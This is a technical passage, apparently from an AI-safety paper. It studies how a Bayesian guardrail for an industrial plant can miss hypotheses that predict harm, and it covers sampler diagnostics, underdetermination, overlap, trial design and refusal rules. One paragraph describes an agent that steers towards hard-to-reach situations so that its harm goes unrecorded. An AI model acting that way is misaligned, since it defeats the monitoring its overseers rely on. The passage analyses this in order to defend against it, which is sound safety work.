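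A guardrail that relies on $\hat k$ should therefore also reweight its harm estimate, using $\sum_i w_i\,r(h_i)/\sum_i w_i$ in place of the plain average. For the sampler that draws A and B equally often, the plain average is 0.0015 and the reweighted estimate is 0.00105, which is the correct average over A and B. Reweighting cannot add C to the estimate if the sampler never draws it.

Huggins and colleagues propose bounds on the error that catch the inaccuracies $\hat k$ missed. But the bounds assume the approximation gives some probability to everything the true posterior does, and they use averages over the approximation's draws. For the plant's faulty sampler, the estimated error would be zero.

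### Comparing normalising constants

The average weight contains information that the effective sample size discards. If the sampler can draw only some of the hypotheses, its average weight estimates the total reward of those hypotheses and not the total of all of them. In Xu's notation, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w]=Z\,(1-M_{\text{supp}}),$$

where $M_{\text{supp}}$ is the share of the posterior held by hypotheses that the sampler never draws. An engineer with an independent estimate of $Z$ could solve for $M_{\text{supp}}$. At the plant, the average weight is $6.05\times10^{-30}$ and $Z$ is $3.1\times10^{-25}$, so the missing share is 0.99998.

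The independent estimate can come from annealed importance sampling or sequential Monte Carlo. Both methods start with draws from a distribution that is easy to sample, such as the prior, and move them towards the posterior in stages. For example, each stage can raise the likelihood to a higher power, from 0 up to 1. Annealed importance sampling gives each draw a weight and updates it at each stage. Sequential Monte Carlo also resamples, copying draws with large weights and dropping many with small ones, and then moves the resulting draws at random.

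With 1,000 draws from the plant's prior, about ten would start at C, and the estimate of $Z$ would be about right. But suppose C had a prior of one in a million, with A and B sharing the rest equally. C would still have 84 per cent of the posterior, but 99.9 per cent of the time, none of the 1,000 draws would start there. Unless a later move reached C, the reference method would get the same total as the faulty sampler, and the comparison would not reveal that C was missing. Feng and colleagues also point out that tempering and particle methods in general cannot account for a region that none of their draws has reached.

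Even a perfect value of $Z$ leaves another fault undetected. A sampler can draw every hypothesis but in the wrong proportions, and the average weight then equals $Z$ exactly. Xu therefore splits the missing probability $M$ into two parts. If $p_j$ is the posterior share of region $j$ and $q_j$ is the share that the sampler gives it, then

$$M=\sum_j\max(0,\,p_j-q_j).$$

The regions that the sampler never draws contribute $M_{\text{supp}}$ to this sum, and the regions that it draws too rarely contribute the rest.

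The effective sample size detects when a sampler has drawn hypotheses in the wrong proportions, but not when it has missed a region. Comparing normalising constants detects missed regions but not wrong proportions. The table shows both checks for four samplers on variant two of the plant.

| Sampler | Missing share $M$ | Effective sample size | Average weight divided by $Z$ | Harm, plain average | Harm, reweighted |
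|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only A and B, in proportion | 0.99998 | 1.00 | 0.00002 | 0.00105 | 0.00105 |
| Only A and B, equally often | 0.99998 | 0.55 | 0.00002 | 0.0015 | 0.00105 |
| C in 1 draw out of 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

A guardrail that uses the plain average of the last sampler's samples would approve the high-load run. The effective sample size would reveal the problem, though comparing normalising constants would not. Reweighting the samples would correct the estimate.

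Xu confirmed the pattern with 12 samplers that reached every region of their targets but put up to 64 per cent of the probability in the wrong regions. Sequential Monte Carlo gave a missing share of 0.0000 for all 12. The distinction between missing a region and giving it the wrong probability depends partly on the number of draws. A sampler that draws C once in a million times has the wrong proportions in theory, but in any sample of ordinary size it looks as if it has missed C entirely.

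### Looking outside the sampler's draws

Training and weighting both start from the sampler's draws, so finding C requires candidates from another source, such as the prior. Yao and colleagues propose a test that draws a hypothesis from the prior, simulates data from it and checks whether the approximation tends to err in one direction. They expect this to reveal a missing peak unless the prior is too restrictive. At the plant, about ten of 1,000 simulated logs would come from C, and the sampler would return only A and B for all of them. But C is easy to detect this way because its prior is as high as 0.01. If the prior halved with each bit of description, a particular hypothesis 60 bits long would come up about once in $10^{18}$ simulations.

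A search that climbs towards high rewards can do better. Feng and colleagues scatter points with random noise, move each one uphill to a nearby peak of the target, and then move it randomly around that peak for a short time. They add these points to a sampler's training data. On two test problems, both versions with this search found every peak, while the methods without it missed some. Malek and colleagues train a second GFlowNet to search for the first one's mistakes. Its reward is the original reward plus a multiple of the first network's loss, so it favours trajectories that the first has not yet learned.

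### Xu's three-step check

Xu uses such a search to test a finished sampler instead of improving its training. The argument is that finding one point in a missing region costs less than teaching the sampler to visit it. The check has three steps:

1. Start an optimiser from many widely scattered points, and record each peak of the target that it reaches. Second derivatives help it to settle on true peaks and to merge duplicates.
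2. Estimate the probability around each peak from its height and curvature, as if the peak were bell-shaped. Divide by the total to get the shares $\hat p_j$.
3. Draw from the sampler, assign each draw to the nearest peak, and count the draws to get the shares $\hat q_j$. The estimated missing share is $\sum_j\max(0,\hat p_j-\hat q_j)$.

A poor bell-shaped approximation in step 2 doesn't harm the result if it overstates every peak by the same factor, because the factor cancels when the shares are computed. The check never uses the sampler's density, so it also works for samplers whose draws have probabilities we can't calculate. The effective sample size and $\hat k$ can't be computed for those samplers.

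Xu tested the check on the eight clusters, on a harder target with 32 peaks, and on a stretched and rotated version of that harder target. The true missing share was known in each case. The table compares the check's average error over five runs with that of the best sequential Monte Carlo setting, and shows how many runs passed the check's own reliability test.

| Target | Error, 256 starts | Passed | Error, 1,024 starts | Passed | Error, sequential Monte Carlo |
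|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clusters | 0.0183 | 1 of 5 | 0.0001 | 3 of 5 | 0.0154 |
| 32 peaks | 0.0014 | 1 of 5 | 0.0014 | 5 of 5 | 0.0080 |
| 32 peaks, rotated | 0.0008 | 0 of 5 | 0.0007 | 5 of 5 | 0.1108 |

With 256 starts, the check used 2.7 per cent as much computation as training the sampler. Sequential Monte Carlo used 70 per cent as much for the clusters and 282 per cent as much for the other targets. Parallel tempering, which runs copies of the search at several temperatures and does not need a normalising constant, also found the right answer on a 32-peak target, but used about 16 times as much computation as the check.

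The reliability test compares the full search with one that uses a quarter of the starts. A run passes if the total probability found and the number of peaks are each less than 10 per cent higher in the full search, and if peaks that only one start reached hold less than 5 per cent of the total probability. Of 60 combinations of target, number of starts and random seed, 16 passed, and 15 of those had an error below 0.01. The exception was a run that searched the eight clusters from few starts.

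These results make the headline overhead of 2.7 per cent somewhat optimistic for a guardrail. At that overhead, only two of 15 runs passed the reliability test, although most of the estimates were accurate. With 1,024 starts, 13 of 15 passed, but the overhead rose to about 10 per cent on the eight clusters. It also grows with the number of dimensions, and Xu estimates that the check would take as long as training at about 700 dimensions. Xu chose the limits of 10 and 5 per cent by judgement and did not calibrate them on other targets, so a pass rate on these three benchmarks may not carry over to a guardrail.

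### Why no search can certify completeness

A search can miss a peak without any sign that it has. If each start has probability $\alpha$ of reaching the peak, all $R$ starts miss it with probability $(1-\alpha)^R$. With 1,024 starts, this probability is about 3 in 100,000 for a peak that one start in 100 reaches, and 37 per cent for a peak that one start in 1,024 reaches. If both the full search and the smaller one miss a peak, it does not affect the comparison between them, so the run can pass however much probability the peak holds.

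Xu proves a more general result for any method that examines a target at a finite number of points and reads its values and first two derivatives with finite precision. Suppose such a method has examined a target that the sampler covers completely. A narrow bump added far from all the examined points can hold 99 per cent of the new total while changing each reading by less than the method can detect. The method then gives the same answer for both targets, although the sampler misses none of the first and at least 99 per cent of the second. The argument assumes that space is unbounded, so there is always room for the bump.

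The problem also arises in practice, as a test on a cluster of 13 atoms shows. The cluster has about 1,500 stable arrangements, and 6,000 starts of the optimiser found between 413 and 446 of them. At low temperatures, one arrangement holds nearly all the probability, and the search finds it easily. At higher temperatures, several arrangements share the probability. At the three highest, the arrangements found by 500 starts held only 3 or 4 per cent of it on average. The most probable arrangements were often ones the optimiser seldom reached. Xu found no temperature at which more than one arrangement was important and the check was reliable.

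### What could replace derivatives for discrete hypotheses

Xu's check requires a target that varies smoothly, because step 2 uses second derivatives. Xu says the check does not apply to samplers over discrete spaces, and a guardrail's hypotheses may be discrete objects such as programs, sentences or causal diagrams. The check might still cover the numerical parameters within one program or diagram, but the important hypothesis that the sampler missed may have a different structure.

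Each step has a possible discrete substitute. For step 1, a search could start from many hypotheses, change one part at a time and keep every change that raises the reward. *Local Search GFlowNets* (2023) already uses local search of discrete objects to improve training. Malek and colleagues' second network, which searches for high losses, could also propose candidates. Step 2 becomes easier because a single discrete hypothesis has an exact reward and needs no estimate of curvature. If several hypotheses mean nearly the same thing but are worded differently, the program would have to add up their rewards.

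In step 3, the program could use backward trajectories to calculate the probability of drawing each candidate, instead of counting draws. *Avoid What You Know* describes a related quantity, the induced reward, which is the reward implied by what the network has learned. The induced reward should match the true reward everywhere. For the GFlowNet that draws C once in a million times, the induced reward of C is $6\times10^{-36}$ and the true reward is $3\times10^{-25}$, so the mismatch is obvious as soon as someone proposes C.

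This would work well at the plant if the search could change the spike rate. Raising A's rate from 0.001 to 0.05, and shrinking its other two probabilities in proportion, multiplies A's likelihood by about 2.6 million. But a better explanation might require two new parts, such as a faulty valve and a rule for when it sticks. If each part alone lengthened the hypothesis without improving the fit, a search that accepted only improvements would reject both and never try them together. No experiment has shown how often a discrete version of Xu's check would miss such a hypothesis.

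Discrete hypotheses allow one kind of certificate that Xu's theorem rules out for arbitrary targets. Because the priors sum to one and the likelihood has an upper limit, unexamined hypotheses can add to $Z$ at most their total prior times that limit. If shifts are independent, no hypothesis can give the plant's log a higher likelihood than C's $3.1\times10^{-23}$, because C matches the observed proportions exactly. To prove that A and B hold at least 99 per cent of the posterior, the engineers would have to examine all but 2 billionths of the prior. In variant two, they have left 1 per cent unexamined, which is a reason for doubt even before anyone finds C.

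The certificate is much harder to obtain for a realistic hypothesis space. A hypothesis that predicted the exact order of the shifts could have a likelihood of 1, and the prior probability of all unexamined hypotheses together would then have to be below about $6\times10^{-32}$. The engineers would usually have to settle for a search that had stopped finding anything new.

### When the explanation is outside the hypothesis space

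In variant one, C has no prior probability, so a sampler that returns only A and B in the right proportions is correct. Its effective sample size is 1.00, its average weight equals $Z$, and a search of every hypothesis in the space finds nothing missing. Even the certificate holds, because none of the prior is left unexamined.

None of these diagnostics can find an explanation outside the hypothesis space. Each compares the sampler with the prior times the likelihood, and that product is zero for C however well C fits the data. More computing power would only confirm that the sampler is drawing correctly from a hypothesis space that omits C. The spike count does not depend on C's prior, so its p-value is 7 in 100 million in both variants. Engineers then have to work out which fault caused the low p-value.

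## Explanations that fit the past but differ on the proposed action

Every check on the plant had the five spikes to detect. Suppose instead that all 100 past shifts ran at ordinary load, and that 90 ended steady, 10 warm and none with a spike, much as A predicts. A new hypothesis, D, agrees with A about every ordinary shift but gives the high-load run a harm probability of 0.20, where A gives 0.001. Suppose also that D is true. For example, a weld might hold at every pressure the plant has reached so far but fail at the pressure of a high-load run.

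Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence does not determine what to believe. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. From the total, we can rule out six oranges, but we can't tell whether the shopper bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, the new log makes A about 37 times as likely as B but gives no reason to prefer A to D.

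### Why no statistic can tell them apart

On ordinary shifts, A and D give the same distribution, so the KL divergence between them is zero. They assign the same likelihood to any log of ordinary shifts, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however long the log grows.

Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove a general version of this for an agent that chooses among several arms. Let $\nu$ and $\nu'$ be two accounts of the arms, $\nu_a$ and $\nu'_a$ their distributions for arm $a$, and $N_a$ the number of times the agent chooses that arm. For any event $E$ that the collected data can decide,

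$$\sum_a \mathbb{E}_\nu[N_a]\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu_a\,\|\,\nu'_a)\;\ge\;d\big(\Pr\nolimits_\nu(E),\Pr\nolimits_{\nu'}(E)\big),$$

where $d(x,y)=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$, which is zero only if $x=y$. The left side is the average log-likelihood advantage of $\nu$ over $\nu'$ when $\nu$ is true, an identity that *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression* (2020) restates. The result requires the two accounts to allow the same outcomes on each arm. It covers any rule for choosing arms from past observations and any rule for stopping, provided the stopping rule eventually ends the data collection.

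The plant has two arms, ordinary load and high load. If D is true, an ordinary shift adds nothing to the sum, and a high-load run adds 0.88 nats. The log contains 100 ordinary shifts and no high-load runs, so the sum is zero and every event, including an alarm firing, has the same probability under A and D. An alarm with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate under A therefore fires 5 per cent of the time under D, whether it uses a predictive check, a surprise measure or an e-process.

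Evidence against a hypothesis thus accumulates at a rate equal to its divergence from the truth on the data someone collects. If one shift in fifty had run at high load, evidence would have accumulated at 0.018 nats per shift, so an alarm would have been possible but slow.

Testing the high-load run directly would also be dangerous. By the same inequality, deciding between A and D with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way takes at least 12 high-load runs on average if A is true. One simple rule is to make 14 runs and reject A if any of them causes harm. If D is true, those runs have a 96 per cent chance of causing at least one harm.

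### When the guardrail uses D, and when it does not

Suppose a guardrail gives D a prior of 0.01 and A and B priors of 0.495 each. After the 100 shifts, D's posterior probability is 0.019. The table compares this guardrail with one that uses only A and B, under two rules. One rule applies the threshold of 0.01 to the posterior average, and the other applies it to the highest prediction in the cautious set.

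| Hypotheses used | Average harm estimate | Highest harm prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 0.0049: approve | 0.20: refuse |
| A and B | 0.0010: approve | 0.002: approve |

A guardrail that averages over hypotheses approves the run even when D is one of them, because D's small prior keeps its weight low. A guardrail that uses the cautious maximum refuses the run. D stays in the cautious set indefinitely, because ordinary shifts never lower its odds relative to A.

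If the guardrail does not use D, both rules approve the run, and the fit is excellent. The chi-squared discrepancy under A is 0.10, compared with an average of 2 for data that A generates. The smallest-ratio alarm is at 0.0016 and fires only above 1,000.

Sampler diagnostics can help if D is in the hypothesis space but the sampler never draws it, though their usual standards may be too loose. D holds only 2 per cent of the posterior, so an independent estimate of the normalising constant would have to be accurate to within 2 per cent to reveal the omission. Leaving out that 2 per cent is enough to change a cautious guardrail's decision from refusal to approval.

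The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists are unlikely to think of all the plausible alternatives to the theories they accept. His critics reply that individual scientists may fail at this while science as a whole succeeds. In *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, Ruhmkorff (2011) argues that two answers to this criticism are inadequate, and that Stanford has not given evidence that currently accepted theories are likely to have plausible alternatives no one has thought of. Even if Ruhmkorff is right about science as a whole, the designers of a single guardrail are more like an individual scientist.

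### Assumptions that might exclude D

In their 2026 paper on the disinterested predictor, Bengio and colleagues make two assumptions that appear to address this problem. One is that every future event shares its causal mechanism with some past event, as when the same laws of physics govern both. This excludes a hypothesis in which the laws governing the plant change tomorrow. But it does not exclude D, because a single unchanging mechanism could relate pressure to weld failure. Under D, past shifts followed the same mechanism, at pressures where it did no harm.

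The other assumption is that, as the data grow, they become as informative about the true causal model as all the observable facts together. Observable facts are those that the data-collection process has some chance of recording, and whatever follows from them. If the process never records a high-load run, the outcome of such a run need not be an observable fact, so the assumption could hold even if A and D stayed tied forever. If the process will eventually record such runs, the tie will break, but the assumption doesn't specify when, and the guardrail has to decide about the first run before then.

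### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

A guardrail may also learn about harm from an unreliable record. In their oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues consider two hypotheses about what the guardrail's harm variable means. It could mean that harm has occurred or that the record shows harm has occurred. The hypotheses make the same predictions while the record works, so the odds between them stay at their prior value.

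When harm goes unrecorded, the data favour the wrong hypothesis. Suppose the plant makes ten high-load runs with its harm sensor disconnected. If D is right about the danger, about two of the runs cause harm, but the log shows none. The hypothesis that the log tracks real harm gives ten harmless entries a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or 0.11. The hypothesis that the variable only describes the record gives them a probability of 1, so the odds in its favour increase by a factor of about nine. Each unrecorded harm therefore raises the probability the guardrail assigns to such runs being safe.

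Bengio and colleagues suggest a partial defence based on the cautious set. As the threshold $\alpha$ for joining the set approaches zero, the probability approaches one that the set contains both hypotheses at all times before the first failure. If the hypothesis about real harm also counts tampering with the record as harmful, the guardrail can refuse the first attempt to tamper. This defence does not help with a sensor that wears out on its own, because there is no action to refuse.

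They also describe how an agent might exploit the gap. If the record is accurate except in a few situations that are hard to reach, an agent could steer towards those situations so that harm goes unrecorded. Designers therefore cannot assume that hypotheses will disagree about a proposed action only by chance.

### Whether the past includes anything like the proposed action

A guardrail can check whether its evidence bears on an action even if its hypotheses don't include D. At the plant, it would check the 100 past shifts and find that none ran at high load. Researchers who estimate treatment effects call the corresponding requirement overlap, or positivity.

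D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, define overlap using the propensity score, $e(x)$, the probability that a case with characteristics $x$ receives the treatment. Overlap requires $0<e(x)<1$, and strict overlap requires $\eta\le e(x)\le 1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta>0$. Without overlap, the data cannot identify the treatment's effect unless the researcher adds assumptions about how outcomes depend on treatment. At the plant, high load is the treatment and its propensity score is zero, so A's harm prediction of 0.001 comes entirely from an assumption about how harm depends on load.

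Overlap is harder to satisfy when the records are more detailed. Researchers often record many characteristics so that they can adjust for whatever influenced both the treatment and the outcome. But the more they record, the more closely the characteristics predict who gets the treatment. D'Amour and colleagues prove that if half the cases receive the treatment, strict overlap limits the KL divergence between the characteristics of treated and untreated cases to

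$$(1-2\eta)\,\ln\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$ the limit is 1.76 nats, however many characteristics the researcher records. If each one added 0.05 nats of new information, the total would exceed the limit at the thirty-sixth. Strict overlap also implies that no classifier can tell treated from untreated cases with accuracy above $1-\eta$. Engineers could test this by training a classifier to predict past operators' choices from the plant's condition. Accuracy well above 90 per cent on fresh data would be evidence against strict overlap with $\eta=0.1$.

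Load varies continuously, so the plant may have run close to the proposed load but never at exactly that load. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) argues that positivity then makes sense only with some form of extrapolation, and raises the question of how close past data must be to count. *Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) distinguishes filling a gap between observed cases, which may succeed without positivity, from going beyond them, which is much harder. A high-load run is the harder case because its load is higher than any in the log.

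*Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) describes a check for this that King and Zeng proposed in 2006. A case passes if it lies inside the convex hull of the comparison cases, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. They noted that this check is hard to pass with many variables. Suppose 100 past shifts each have 50 independent sensor readings that scatter symmetrically around their averages. Even a shift with exactly average readings on every sensor would lie outside the hull half the time.

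Some methods give no estimate where overlap is missing. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) presents one that sorts cases into groups, abstains for groups without overlap, and lets a reader see which cases it excludes. According to *Regression and Causality* (2020), little can be done about severe violations of overlap except to change the question or the target population. For the plant, that could mean evaluating a smaller increase in load.

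An overlap check covers only the variables in the records. If all past high-load runs had taken place before a weld began to corrode, and nobody had recorded the corrosion, those runs would not settle whether the next one is safe. But every proposed action is new in some respect, even if only in its date. Deciding which differences matter requires a theory of the plant, and the check is supposed to test the guardrail's theories.

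### Looking for disagreement

A guardrail can also measure how much its hypotheses disagree about the proposed action. With D included, the harm predictions have a standard deviation of 0.027, more than five times their average. An engineer who saw that spread would know that the low average hid a serious possibility. But the guardrail must draw enough hypotheses to include D. Because D has 1.9 per cent of the posterior, a sample of 50 hypotheses would miss it 38 per cent of the time.

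If D is missing, A and B agree closely, as they did when C was missing. The guardrail could instead search for a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues list efficient search for such cautious hypotheses as an open problem and suggest training a network to propose them. For a rival like D, the search could be short. Changing A's harm prediction for a load that the plant has never tried leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the new hypothesis is less probable than A only because its longer description gives it a lower prior.

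The same method works for any untried action, including safe ones. A search that accepted every such exception would find a reason to refuse every untried action, so its usefulness depends on a prior that distinguishes a plausible cause, such as a weak weld, from an arbitrary exception.

### Trials that separate rivals

The plant may be able to learn about the high-load run from a less dangerous experiment. Statisticians have long studied how to choose experiments that discriminate between models. *A robust optimization approach to experimental design for model discrimination* (2011) contrasts this with the more common aim of estimating a single model's parameters precisely.

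In 1975, Atkinson and Fedorov proposed a criterion that *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) develops. If $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the two models' predictions and $\xi(x)$ is the share of trials run under condition $x$, the best design solves

$$\max_{\xi}\;\min_{\theta_2}\;\sum_x \xi(x)\,\big(\eta_1(x,\bar\theta_1)-\eta_2(x,\theta_2)\big)^2.$$

The experimenter fixes the first model's parameters at $\bar\theta_1$ and fits the second model's parameters, $\theta_2$, to match the first model as closely as possible. The design puts trials where the remaining gap is largest. Dette (2015), in *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs*, uses a version with the KL divergence in place of the squared gap, which also covers outcomes that are not normally distributed. This version averages over a prior on the parameters, so it depends less on a single guess but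 can require comparing many models.

Suppose the plant's engineers can run brief trials at slightly higher loads and shut down safely if a spike occurs. Under A, the probability of a spike is 0.001 in any trial. Under D, it is 0.002 at 10 per cent above ordinary load and 0.05 at 30 per cent above. If D is true, a trial at 30 per cent above provides, on average, about 380 times as much evidence against A as a trial at 10 per cent above (0.15 nats compared with 0.0004). The engineers should choose the higher load if a spike at that load is still harmless.

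A spike on the first such trial would raise D's probability from 0.02 to 0.50, and even the averaging guardrail would then refuse the high-load run. If no spikes occurred, D would leave the cautious set after 74 trials, with $\alpha$ just under 0.0005. If D were true, the chance of seeing no spike in 74 trials would be only 2 per cent.

Trials also help a guardrail that has never considered D, because they might reveal a misfit that the ordinary log did not. Under both A and B, the probability of a spike is 0.001 per trial, so one spike in 20 trials would have a p-value of 0.02, and further spikes would soon make the misfit obvious.

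The trials cannot detect a rival explanation that makes the same predictions as A at 30 per cent above ordinary load and differs only at full high load. The engineers could raise the load in small steps, each safely reversible, but if the weld fails abruptly, there may be no warning at the previous step. The guardrail also should not depend on the AI system running such trials unprompted. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2011 result that strategies designed to maximise reward while learning perform poorly at identifying the best option.

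### Data from interventions

Even a log with many high-load runs may not show that high load is safe. Suppose operators had chosen high load 200 times without harm, but only on days when the cooling system was at full capacity. The log would fit both the explanation that high load is safe regardless of cooling and the explanation that it is safe only with full cooling. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* notes that a correlation between violent video games and playground aggression does not establish that the games cause the aggression, because bullying or parental neglect could lead children both to play the games and to be aggressive.

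If the engineers chose the load at random, it would no longer depend on the state of the cooling system, and the records would include high loads with reduced cooling. They could not ethically do this at dangerous loads, so they would have to use the smaller trials there. Randomizing the load also helps only with conditions that vary during the experiment. If cooling stayed at full capacity throughout, the results would not distinguish between the two explanations.

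Bengio and colleagues require their Predictor to answer questions about interventions, and suggest including small, deliberately created examples in its training data. These would teach it the difference between setting a variable and observing it, but not how the weld behaves at high load. Observations made after deployment can be added only to the data for a later training run. Until then, the plant's trials could affect an estimate only if their results were included in the query as context.

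### Whether such caution makes the guardrail useless

A guardrail that refused every unfamiliar action would be safe only because it allowed nothing new, and even its fallback might be unfamiliar in some circumstances. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, and it can persist however large the data set grows. For example, if A were true, the cautious guardrail would refuse a safe high-load run indefinitely because of D.

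But the cautious rule refuses an action only if a sufficiently probable hypothesis predicts harm, so unfamiliarity alone is not enough. The entry rule for the cautious set also limits how many hypotheses it can admit. With A at 0.955 and $\alpha$ at 0.0005, the set has room for at most about 90 others, because the posterior probabilities cannot add up to more than one. The guardrail therefore cannot include every conceivable exception, although a single hypothesis such as "any load above the highest yet tried is dangerous" could still block many actions.

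A refusal can also lead to more evidence, since the engineers can then check the weld, try a smaller load or make the action reversible. Refusing one high-load run while they make 74 short trials may be a small loss compared with the harm it could prevent. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. Seventeen harmless high-load runs would remove D from the cautious set, but if D were true, a mentor without special knowledge would have a 98 per cent chance of causing harm while attempting them.

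Some actions have no small or reversible version. If the high-load run were one of these, and there were no other evidence about the weld, the decision would depend on the priors. Once B's probability had become negligible, an averaging guardrail would refuse the run only if D had more than 4.5 per cent of the combined probability of A and D. Ordinary shifts would not change that share, however many there were.

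## Deciding when to refuse

An alarm protects nobody until a rule connects it to the guardrail's decisions. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed the simplest form of the problem, for pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify a case. Engineers call this the reject option. Chow's rule compares the expected cost of the best available answer with the cost of giving none. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) writes it for any loss $L$. If $\lambda$ is the cost of abstaining, the system abstains whenever

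$$\min_a \mathbb{E}[L(a)\mid D]\ge\lambda.$$

If a harm at the plant counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss from approving the high-load run equals its probability of harm. The threshold of 0.01 then implies an expected loss of 0.01 from refusing. Suppose that 0.001 of this comes from the chance that the fallback causes harm, and the other 0.009 from lost production. The loss from refusing can differ between actions, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a rule that allows for this. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) places the loss from refusing between the loss from a correct decision and the loss from an error. If refusing were worse than an error, the system would never refuse.

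Some designers cannot put a number on how bad a refusal is. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses an alternative that caps the error rate among accepted cases and accepts as many cases as the cap allows.

Either way, the probabilities have to be right. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of them, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that his rule is not optimal when the posterior probabilities contain errors. In variant one, Chow's rule approves the run because 0.00105 is below 0.01.

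Abstention can be very valuable when the prior is right. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (2026) studies a learner that has a fixed number of trials to find the best of several options and may decline to answer in a small share of cases. The chance of an undetected error then falls exponentially with the number of trials, whereas it falls polynomially for a learner that must always answer. The gain depends on how often the prior produces near-ties between the top two options. A missing explanation does not look like a near-tie. Here, A has a posterior probability of 0.954, and A and B both favour approval.

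### The option to wait

*Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* adds a further question, whether to act now or wait to learn more. Suppose an inspection of the plant costs 0.002 and reveals whether the high-load run is dangerous. Let $p$ be the probability that some unexplained cause gives the run a harm probability of 0.20, and let the harm probability otherwise be 0.001. The expected costs are

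$$\text{approve: }0.001+0.199p,\qquad \text{refuse: }0.01,\qquad \text{inspect: }0.003+0.009p.$$

The last formula includes the loss from refusing if the inspection finds a danger. Approval has the lowest expected loss if $p$ is below about 1 per cent, and outright refusal does only if $p$ is above 78 per cent. Between those values, the engineers should inspect. If they can't inspect, they should refuse once $p$ exceeds 4.5 per cent.

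The guardrail's posterior covers only A and B, so it gives no value for $p$. The four rules below handle this in different ways.

### A veto while the alarm is on

The bluntest rule blocks every consequential action once the alarm has fired. With the smallest-ratio alarm set at 1,000 and a spike on every twentieth shift, blocking begins at shift 80. The rule doesn't use the harm estimate, so it isn't affected by A and B understating the danger by a factor of about 190.

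The veto also blocks actions that have nothing to do with pressure. An engineer might want to exempt them, but deciding which actions the misfit affects requires a theory of the plant, and the alarm has just discredited the available ones. The veto offers no protection before shift 80.

### Lowering the permitted harm

A graded rule lowers the limit as the evidence of misfit grows. A simple version divides the limit of 0.01 by the smallest ratio whenever that ratio is above 1. At shift 40 the ratio is 7.6, so the limit falls to 0.0013, and the run passes because its estimate of 0.0012 is just under that. The third spike raises the ratio to 98 at shift 60, and the guardrail refuses, 20 shifts before the veto would begin.

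This rule still relies on harm estimates from hypotheses that fit badly. By shift 100 the limit is about 5 in 10 million, but an action would pass if its probability of harm under A and B were one in a billion, however wrong that figure was.

Economists have developed a more principled version. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes doubt about which posited model is correct from doubt that any of them is. The cautious set addresses only the first. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020), a decision-maker who considers the worst case over only the posited models counts as neutral towards misspecification. One who fears misspecification also considers nearby distributions that have no scientific motivation of their own and serve as a "protective belt".

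Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets this fear depend on the data. For each hypothesis, one imagines an opponent who can change the probabilities for the worse but pays a price for each nat of KL divergence. If a hypothesis gives an action a harm probability of $q$ and harm costs 1, the opponent's best move raises the effective harm to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\big(1+q(e^{\lambda}-1)\big).$$

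Here $\lambda$ measures concern about misspecification. Lanzani sets it to the gap in average log-likelihood per observation between an unrestricted fit and the best hypothesis, divided by a constant $c$. For the plant's log, the gap is 0.148 nats. With $c=0.04$, $\lambda$ is 3.7 and the effective harm averaged over A and B is 0.011, so the guardrail refuses. With $c=0.05$, the effective harm is 0.006 and the guardrail approves. Lanzani does not offer a value of $c$ that works for every decision.

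A small example shows why an ordinary Bayesian needs such a correction. An agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, winning or losing one unit on each bet. The coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but the agent considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 90 and 40 per cent. The posterior settles on 40 per cent, which is closer to the truth in KL divergence. The agent therefore bets on tails for ever and loses an average of 0.2 units per toss, when it would have lost nothing by staying out.

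Lanzani proves that the rule based on average misfit can avoid such losses and still act well when the hypotheses are nearly right. In some decision problems, any rule fails if its level of caution grows systematically faster or slower than the average misfit. This is an argument against a veto based on total evidence, because even a trivial error eventually produces enough evidence to trigger it.

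The theorem requires a single best-fitting hypothesis whatever the agent does, which excludes cases like A and D, where ordinary shifts cannot separate two explanations that make different predictions about high load. It also applies only to long-run average payoffs, and a plant may not survive its first serious accident. Early on, the rule can block runs far too readily. With $c=0.04$, a warm first shift would be enough to block the run, because an unrestricted fit matches any single observation perfectly.

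### Reserving probability for "none of these"

A third rule puts a number on $p$. It keeps back some probability $\varepsilon$ for "none of these" and assigns a harm probability $u$ to that case. The estimate becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\times0.00105+\varepsilon u.$$

The guardrail refuses the run once the reserve exceeds 4.5 per cent if $u$ is 0.20, or 0.9 per cent if $u$ is 1. If the guardrail starts from B's more cautious prediction of 0.002, these thresholds fall to 4.0 and 0.8 per cent.

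No data determine either number. The figure of 0.20 comes from C, which the designers in variant one don't know about. If they chose 1 to be safe, a guardrail with a reserve of 1 per cent would refuse every action with an untested outcome before the plant had logged any shifts.

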